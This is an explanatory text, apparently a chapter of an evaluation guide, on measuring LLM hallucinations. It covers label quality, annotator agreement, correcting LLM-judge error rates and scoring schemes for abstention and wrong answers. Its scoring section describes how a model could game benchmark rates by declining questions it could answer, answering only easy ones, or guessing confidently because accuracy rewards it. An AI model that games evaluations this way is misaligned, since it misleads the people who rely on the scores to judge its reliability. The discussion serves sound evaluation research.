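The reliability of an AUROC figure depends on the labels used to calculate it. Many studies have labelled an answer as a hallucination if it shares too few words with the reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of questions. They calculated AUROC first with ROUGE labels and then with verdicts from GPT-4o mini.

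Three people checked 200 answers to compare the two kinds of label. ROUGE and GPT-4o mini each identified 96% of the errors, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as errors were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed, so the 40% and 74% figures would probably be higher on ordinary answers.

The new labels lowered many scores, especially for Mistral. These are averages over the three question sets for four of the detectors (Eigenscore and eRank both analyse activations):

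| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, GPT-4o mini | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Eigenscore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| eRank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on one question set, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the new value, but it is 31% of the original value. With Llama, the scores for semantic entropy and perplexity rose slightly.

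Much of the inflation came from answer length. Extra words lower a ROUGE score even when they are true, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the cut-off. A detector that responds to length can therefore predict ROUGE labels without recognising errors. Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. On one question set, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised the AUROC under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

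Answer length was also a useful signal under the better labels because wrong answers tended to be longer, and a new detector should at least beat it. With five worked examples in the prompt before each question, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

### Confident errors and admitted doubt

Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector could gain credit for flagging "I don't know". Kim and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring makes it hard to tell how well detectors perform on confident errors. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers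 should separate the two, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

Kim and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B by asking each question again with up to 30 rewordings, different instructions and different temperature settings. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did, they called it expressed uncertainty when the model expressed doubt in at least one variant, and a confabulation otherwise. The labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. Further variants can still turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

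They labelled the questions twice, the second time adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". This moved most confabulations into expressed uncertainty, cutting their share of wrong answers from 36% to 4%. The detectors saw only the original questions. For the seven detectors based on uncertainty, the average scores and shares of errors missed were:

| Type of error | Score, no invitation | Missed | Score, with invitation | Missed |
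|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.54 | 34% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 | 36% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 23% | 0.57 | 31% |

The detectors flagged expressed uncertainty most often and missed half of the confabulations that remained after the invitation. But the shares missed varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so seven detectors are too few to establish the size of these differences.

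The labels also make the result harder to interpret. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model expresses doubt in just one variant, even if its original answer was a confident error. In those cases, the detector correctly flagged the answer. The finding therefore supports the narrower conclusion that these detectors work best on questions where the model would express doubt if prompted to, and worse where it keeps asserting a falsehood.

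Different signals suited different errors. Detectors that use activations found confabulations more often than semantic illusions, while those that use the model's stated doubt did worst on confabulations. Kim and colleagues associate checking for agreement between samples with detecting semantic illusions, because the model doesn't make these errors every time.

### What the detectors are fit for

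Reference-free detectors are useful for deciding what to check first. If 5% of entities are hallucinated and the detector performs like the best probes, a reviewer who checks only the 13% of entities it flags will find about 70% of the errors. The same flags would be less helpful as warnings to readers, because nearly three in four would mark a correct entity.

Stopping the model whenever a probe flags a possible hallucination has a bigger downside, because it also blocks correct answers. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, where Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but any meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.

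An evaluator can use a detector to estimate a hallucination rate after validating the detector against human labels on answers from the same model to the same kinds of prompt. Published benchmark scores can't replace this step. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, lists the properties that a benchmark for detectors should have and reports that no existing benchmark has all of them. Comparing two models requires validating the detector on both. A detector that relies on uncertainty will miss more errors from the model that states falsehoods more confidently, and could wrongly rank that model as more accurate.

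## Human labels and the validation of automatic metrics

Evaluators test automatic metrics against human labels, but those contain mistakes too, so the first step is to check how reliable they are.

### The labelling procedure

Annotators need written guidelines with examples, because vague instructions produce inconsistent labels. AVeriTeC, a benchmark of fact-checked claims, uses a single label for both conflicting evidence and cherry-picked evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), no model had an F1 above 0.18 on that label.

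The guidelines should also specify which sources annotators may use. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) gave each annotator the prompt, the claim, the sentences around it, up to ten web search results and, for biographies, up to ten Wikipedia passages. Annotators could use only this evidence, not their own knowledge, and they ignored evidence about a different person with the same name. They didn't see the automatic verdicts, which could have influenced them. If the evidence conflicted or covered only part of a claim, they chose "cannot tell from evidence".

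Giving annotators the same evidence as the judge tests the judge fairly, but it doesn't show whether the search missed something. Annotators have to look for evidence themselves to check that.

Annotators should also record the evidence they find. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators noted the page and passage behind each verdict, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. When their labels differed, a verdict of supported or refuted overrode "not enough information", since one person may find a passage that the others miss. Two more people then relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. But the new annotators received the passages the first group had chosen, so this doesn't test whether those were the right passages.

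At least two people should label each item independently. Chen and colleagues trained annotators for two rounds on long documents, and individual annotators were still only about 77% accurate. When two agreed, accuracy was 89%. A third person can settle disagreements, or the annotators can discuss them. The evaluator should keep the original labels, because only those show how often people disagreed before they talked.

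### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It is misleading when errors are rare. In this made-up example, two annotators check 1,000 claims and each marks 50 as errors:

| | B: error | B: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A: correct | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Two annotators, A and B, agree on 920 of 1,000 claims, or 92%. But of the 90 claims that at least one of them marked as errors, both marked only 10. Someone who marked every claim as correct without reading any would agree with annotator A 95% of the time.

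Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from two people who use each label equally often but at random, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level expected by chance gives 0. If each annotator had marked 500 claims as errors and they still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84. Because kappa depends on how common errors are, an evaluator should publish the full table alongside kappa.

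Agreement between annotators also depends on the task. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared the answers of 17 models with verified answers and evidence, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, annotators used search results to judge open-ended claims, and kappa was only 0.50.

### Types of error in summaries

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, tested whether people can also agree on what kind of error a text contains. Crowd workers labelled every sentence in 2,250 machine-written news summaries, three workers to a sentence. They first decided whether the article supported the sentence. If it didn't, they chose from a list of error types. The examples below refer to an article about the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019:

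| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Relation | The regulator rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Entity | The regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | The regulator approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Reference | "They" expect a delay, but the summary hasn't mentioned anyone. |
| Link between statements | Scientists ran trials and then sequenced the virus (the order was the reverse). |
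| Outside the article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a meaning. |

Workers had to score above 85% on a qualifying test, and the researchers kept testing them with planted errors. On the yes-or-no question, 91% of labels matched the majority, and a version of kappa for more than two annotators was 0.58. The 91% is less impressive than it looks because, with three workers and two labels, at least two workers always agree, so the figure can't fall below 67%. A figure of 91% means the workers split two to one on about 27% of sentences.

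The three workers agreed less on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39, even though the comparison included only sentences that all three had marked as errors. The majority's yes-or-no labels matched an expert's well, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 items. These yes-or-no labels are good enough for estimating an error rate, but a breakdown by type needs more caution.

### Borderline cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, used graded labels for cases on which people reasonably disagree. An unsupported statement was "benign" if it was true or sensible and a reader would accept it, "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination at all, and "unwanted" otherwise. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled 660 summaries by ten models. Each summary got the worst label that an annotator had given to any part of it.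 The hallucination rate depends heavily on which labels count:

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 70% | 80% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Llama 3.1 8B only when benign additions were not counted as errors, because about a fifth of Claude's summaries contained benign additions but no more serious errors.

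The annotators first worked independently and then discussed their disagreements, though they could keep a label they were confident in. Agreement before discussion was sometimes as low as zero on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and rose considerably afterward. The published figures were 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations and 0.58 with "questionable" as a separate category. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than independent agreement that the labels are right, because one annotator can talk another into a mistake.

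None of the 12 automatic detectors that Bao and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy above 58%. They had chosen passages on which popular detectors disagreed, so at least one of those detectors was wrong on each passage, and the results don't apply to ordinary summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 71.9% on the same benchmark for a small model with a new prompting method.

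### Experts and revisable labels

Even specialists can miss errors in their own field. In *DeepFact* (March 2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level experts to check reports that AI research tools had written in answer to the experts' own questions. Each expert had published in the relevant area and picked the three of six reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Some of these were simple claims that a cited source clearly supported, and the rest were real sentences to which the researchers had added an error, such as reversing cause and effect.

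The experts got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. About four in five of these claims were unsupported, so the result mainly reflects missed errors and isn't an estimate of the experts' accuracy on a typical report.

Huang and colleagues therefore made the benchmark's labels open to revision. Each claim has a label and a written justification. When a new checking system disagrees with a label, it has to submit its evidence, and an auditor decides which case is stronger. If the auditor accepts the challenge, the label changes, and only then does the system get its score. The same experts acted as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger AI system as the challenger:

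| Round | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Results from the first audit suggest that the improvement didn't come from simply looking at the claims again. On 22.4% of the hidden claims, an expert who had been wrong switched to the AI system's correct verdict. On another 11.2%, both had been wrong, and the experts didn't correct any. The system misled experts on 2.8% of claims, and they rightly rejected its advice on 13.3%.

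The labels could drift towards the verdicts of the systems that challenge them. The researchers used their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, as the challenger in the last two audits. It then scored 83.4% on the revised benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best competing tool, and some of that lead may come from its part in the revisions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the general risk and plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

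### Mistakes in published benchmarks

Benchmarks for fact-checkers contain mistakes. Huang and colleagues examined DeepFact-Eval's disagreements with two existing benchmarks. After they set aside those they attributed to wrong labels or unclear claims, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench.

The SciFact result is open to doubt. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* describes annotation problems in SciFact as relatively rare, and Seo and colleagues found only one ambiguous case among about 90 of its examples. Huang and colleagues checked only cases that counted against their own system, so their audit could only raise its score.

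Auditing labels is hard because the disputed cases are often unclear. When Seo and colleagues reviewed the 344 labels that large models had flagged as possible errors, their two annotators agreed on only 52.4% at first. Among the cases they finally classed as ambiguous, the most common cause was missing or indirect information in the document (38%), followed by wording with several meanings (30%), a need for outside knowledge (20%) and numerical precision (10%).

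### Claims, rates and rankings

Evaluators can use reliable human labels to test whether a metric classifies individual claims correctly, estimates the overall error rate accurately, or ranks models in the right order. A metric that does well on one of these tests may still do poorly on the others.

Sensitivity is the share of false claims that an automatic judge flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it accepts. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, it misses 40 false claims and wrongly flags 40 true ones, so it still reports the correct error rate of 20%, as in the earlier example of FActScore's estimator.

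Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out. As an error rate, it is

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)]

For this judge, that is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. The judge overstates error rates below 20% and understates those above it, so a match with human labels on one model doesn't show that the judge will be accurate on a better one.

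A biased metric can still rank models correctly if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for all of them. But a high correlation with human scores can be misleading if it is computed over a mixture of datasets and systems. Pagnoni and colleagues found that some metrics ranked whole datasets in roughly the right order but did not separate good summaries from bad ones within each dataset. After they controlled for dataset and system, the correlation for FEQA, a question-answering metric, was 0.00, and the highest for any metric was 0.27.

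A validation sample has to include claims that the metric accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected. Only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. The checker was wrong about 235, another 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. An audit of only rejected claims shows how many rejections are false alarms, but not how many errors the checker missed.

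### An audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore as part of a study of five training methods meant to make models more factual. They applied each method to the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. None substantially improved performance on the common tests, and the choice of evaluation method often mattered more than the training.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the five trained models and 50 from the original model. Both judged that 24 of these, such as bare song titles, weren't claims at all. The annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time (a kappa of 0.50). Where they agreed, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.65).

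The 84% agreement rate leaves out the claims that divided the annotators, which were probably the hardest, so it doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person. Compared with each annotator separately, VeriScore agreed on 80% and 75% of claims, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

VeriScore's mistakes were mostly rejections of claims that evidence supported. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. For the original model's biographies, VeriScore accepted 12.0 of 27.6 claims on average, or 43%. If the audit's percentages applied to these biographies, evidence would support about 11.6 of the accepted claims and 5.5 of the rejected ones, or 62% of the total. This is a rough estimate, because the audit also covered other prompts and models.

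The ranking also changed with the evidence source. With web search as the evidence, models trained with two of the methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, had slightly lower precision on biographies than the original model. With Wikipedia as the evidence, both had higher precision, though only FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

A score can mislead even when its verdicts are correct, if it counts irrelevant claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. VeriScore counts such statements as supported. For models that gave long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other prompts. The true drop may be smaller, because annotators agreed that only 55% of the claims the relevance filter removed were irrelevant.

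### Correcting the measured rate

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, the true error rate can be worked out from the observed one. Let π be the true rate and p the observed rate. The judge flags some of the false claims correctly and some of the true claims by mistake, so

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π + (1 − specificity)

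and solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same derivation to language-model judges. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, an observed rate of 12% becomes (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 9.3%. Other true rates would appear as follows:

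| True error rate | Observed error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 4% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

A model that halves its true error rate from 4% to 2% therefore appears to improve only from 8% to 6.5%.

The formula can give impossible results. If this judge flagged only 3% of a sample, the corrected rate would be −2.7%, because the observed rate is below the 5% of true claims that the judge is expected to flag by mistake. A rate this low can occur by chance, or because the judge's specificity is higher than the evaluator thought.

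*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no errors in a batch of conversations with transaction assistants. No correction could recover the true error rate from that result, so only human labels could show what the judge had missed. Correction also requires the judge's sensitivity to be measured in the same unit as the error rate. The study measured a sensitivity of about 20% over patterns of error, but the formula needed the sensitivity over individual conversation turns.

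### Uncertainty and prediction-powered inference

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. If the judge checks n claims, and people separately label m₁ false claims and m₀ true ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Running the judge on more claims reduces only the first term. When errors are rare, uncertainty about specificity matters most, because it affects the verdicts on all the true claims. Dividing by (Se + Sp − 1)² also makes the correction very uncertain for a weak judge.

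An evaluator can get the interval by resampling instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. On 164 pairs with human labels, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

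Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. It starts with the error rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts on a larger one:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the human-labelled sample)

For example, people might find errors in 9% of 500 claims, while the judge flags 11.5% of the same claims and 12% of 2,000 others. The small sample apparently contains slightly fewer errors than usual, so the estimate should go up. PPI++, a common version of the method, sets λ to minimize the variance. A λ of 0.48 gives 9% + 0.48 × 0.5%, or 9.2%. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

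The table compares the expected results for the judge in the earlier example, with a true rate of 9.3%, 2,000 claims for the judge and a separate random sample of 500 for people:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 12% | ± 1.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 9.3% | ± 2.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 9.3% | ± 3.4 points |
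| Prediction-powered inference | 9.3% | ± 2.0 points |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval, but it doesn't include the true value. The standard correction does worse here than ignoring the judge, but it allows the human-labelled sample to contain a different share of errors from the text being measured, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the two samples differ.

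### New models and topics

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the model it checks. Suppose the judge's specificity is 95% on model A's claims but 90% on model B's, and its sensitivity is 80% on both. If the true error rate is 10% for model A and 8% for model B, the judge will flag 12.5% of A's claims and 15.6% of B's. An evaluator who corrects both rates using the sensitivity and specificity measured on model A gets 10% for A and 14.1% for B, and so wrongly ranks A above B.

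Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind in tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many subjects. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing:

| Subject and judge | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
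|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Gemma 4 31B was a fairly consistent judge in mathematics, but in biology it was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large may have done no better than chance on Gemma 3's biology answers. Fiedler also found a case in which correcting both models' results with figures from only one of them reversed the comparison, and the resulting interval seemed to rule out the right answer.

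An evaluator should label a new random sample for each model and each main topic, at least until the results show that the judge's error rates are stable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a set chosen for convenience can make the correction wrong, for example if the content people see most often is also the hardest to judge.

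## Scoring precision, recall and abstention

After correcting for the judge's mistakes, an evaluator has to turn the verdicts into a score. A model can often improve its score without becoming more accurate, for example by answering fewer questions or adding easy facts.

### What each denominator measures

Suppose three models answer the same 100 short questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
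|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 2 | 95 |
| Wrong | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Abstained | 30 | 97 | 0 |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Errors as a share of attempts | 14.3% | 33.3% | 5% |
| Errors as a share of non-correct replies | 25% | 1% | 100% |

The share of all questions shows users how often to expect a false answer, and the share of attempts shows how far to trust an answer the model has given. The share of non-correct replies measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, so model C has a rate of 100% even though it is the most accurate of the three.

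Model B is nearly useless, but it has the lowest error rate by two of the three measures because it hardly ever answers. A model can even lower its errors as a share of non-correct replies by declining questions it could answer correctly. If model C declined 45 of the questions it now gets right, this rate would fall from 100% to 10%, though the model would still make the same five false statements. Its errors as a share of attempts would rise from 5% to 9.1%, but a model can lower that rate too by answering only the questions it finds easiest.

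The share of non-correct replies that are errors is also unstable for a very accurate model. Model C had only five non-correct replies, all of them errors, so replacing one error with an abstention would lower its rate from 100% to 80%. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions so that readers can calculate any of the rates.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis created AA-Omniscience, which counts errors as a share of all replies that are not correct. Its original 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council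 case decided in 2020, because several cases fitted the first version. It dropped a question about the date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of the source rather than the subject.

Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several developers to keep the set difficult. They acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions may favour models from the same family.

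The models answer without tools, and another model grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The two main scores are

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. A partially correct answer is accurate but less detailed than required, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. It counts as zero in the net score, like an abstention, so a model with low confidence in the exact figure can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by rounding.

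Some of the grading rules are unclear. The prompt grades "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28. The paper reserves "not attempted" for replies that give no answer, yet an example in the prompt gives that grade to a reply that names two candidates after an admission of ignorance.

When Jackson and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

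Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version deduct half a point for a wrong answer. Based on the published rates, that would raise GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting from about −10 to 14, and Claude 4.5 Haiku from about −6 to 5. Both would then score higher than a model that refuses every question, and GPT-5 would overtake Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The top net score had risen to 33 by March 2026, when Jackson and colleagues ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 by September. But MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in their September results, at 1%. Models that small usually know few facts, so it presumably declined nearly every question, as model B did.

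In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with the 600 it had previously published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, and the scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

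Removing easy questions affects some measures more than others. If the evaluator dropped 40 questions that model A got right, the model's accuracy would fall from 60% to 33%, and its error rate on attempted questions would rise from 14.3% to 33%. Its errors as a share of non-correct replies would stay at 25%, because that denominator excludes correct answers.

On 1 November 2026, each measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader:

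| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Fable's net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, or 69% of its non-correct replies. Fable therefore gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones.

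These measures are easy to confuse. Carbon led on net score and Argon had a lower hallucination rate, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate.

The company also includes the benchmark in its overall index of model intelligence, where accuracy counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. A model that refused every question would get 5 of those 15 points. A model that answered every question and got 40% right would get only 4, because all its failures would be wrong answers rather than refusals.

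### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report only accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that this encourages hallucination. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains, so guessing improves its expected score whenever p is above zero.

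A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers at random will get about three right and 997 wrong. It scores higher on accuracy than a model that abstains on all 1,000. More generally, if two models can reliably answer the same questions and only one guesses on the rest, the one that guesses gets the higher accuracy score.

OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

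Developers use such scores to compare and improve their models. OpenAI therefore argues that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, and it wants to change the scoring of those benchmarks.

According to IBM Think, OpenAI's o4-mini appeared slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than a small version of GPT-5 but was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of the questions, so it was wrong on at most 48%.

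### Choosing a penalty for wrong answers

Deducting points for wrong answers can make abstention worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. The expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the evaluator sets t = λ / (1 + λ) and solves for the penalty:

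λ = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (OpenAI's paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above one third.

The choice of penalty can decide which model comes first. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, a French news report from early October 2026, gives results that apparently come from the original AA-Omniscience questions. Argon had an accuracy of 51% and a hallucination rate of 15%, against 63% and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Ignoring partially correct answers, about 7% of Argon's replies were wrong and 19% of Astra's. Their scores under different penalties would be:

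| Answer only above this confidence | Penalty | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 51 | 63 |
| 33% | 0.5 | 47 | 54 |
| 50% | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 75% | 3 | 29 | 6 |
| 90% | 9 | −15 | −107 |

The two models tie at the benchmark's penalty of 1, despite their very different error rates. The other rows assume that the models would answer the same questions under any penalty. Astra might decline more often if its prompt specified a 9-point penalty for wrong answers, but the AA-Omniscience prompt states only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

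OpenAI proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in the instructions for every question, as some school and university entrance exams do. A single model could then score best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the threshold is secret, a model that often abstains will do well under a large penalty and one that rarely abstains will do well under a small penalty, even if both have learned the same facts.

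### Objections to penalties

One objection is that penalties could produce models that rarely answer. Kate Soule, a product manager at IBM, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that a model that always says "I don't know" isn't very useful. Under OpenAI's scheme, such a model scores 0 and could do better by answering whenever its confidence is above the threshold. But on a difficult test, a score of 0 can rank high, as it did when AA-Omniscience came out. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy next to the net score.

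The right penalty also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong drug dose matters more than the wrong year for a film. OpenAI accepts that the ideal penalty would reflect this harm, but considers that impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. Testing at several stated thresholds is a reasonable compromise, since readers can then pick the result closest to their needs.

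A model may also misjudge how likely it is to be right. Suppose only 60% of the answers it is 95% sure of are correct. At a threshold of 90%, those answers would lose an average of 3 points each (0.6 − 9 × 0.4). The penalty is fair because the model is unreliable for a user who needs 90% confidence. OpenAI suggests comparing a model's right and wrong answers across thresholds to see whether it follows them.

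New scoring rules are less certain to reduce hallucinations in practice. OpenAI's proof covers only which reply scores highest under a given rule, not how strongly benchmark rules influence developers. Claude Opus 4 left most SimpleQA Verified questions unanswered, even though abstaining can't raise accuracy, so some developers already accept lower accuracy for the sake of caution. OpenAI's paper also includes no experiment in which changing the scoring made a model more truthful.

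Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, told IBM Think that penalising "I don't know" less during early training might harm performance, because researchers don't fully understand why the current method works so well.

Grading replies as correct, incorrect or abstained doesn't show how serious an error is, as OpenAI acknowledges. This limitation matters most for long answers, where a biography with one wrong date would count the same as one that is wrong throughout.

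### F1@K for long answers

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. It doesn't measure how much the answer covers, so a biography that consists of one true claim scores 100%. Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it actually includes. Recall is harder to measure because there is usually no complete list of those facts.

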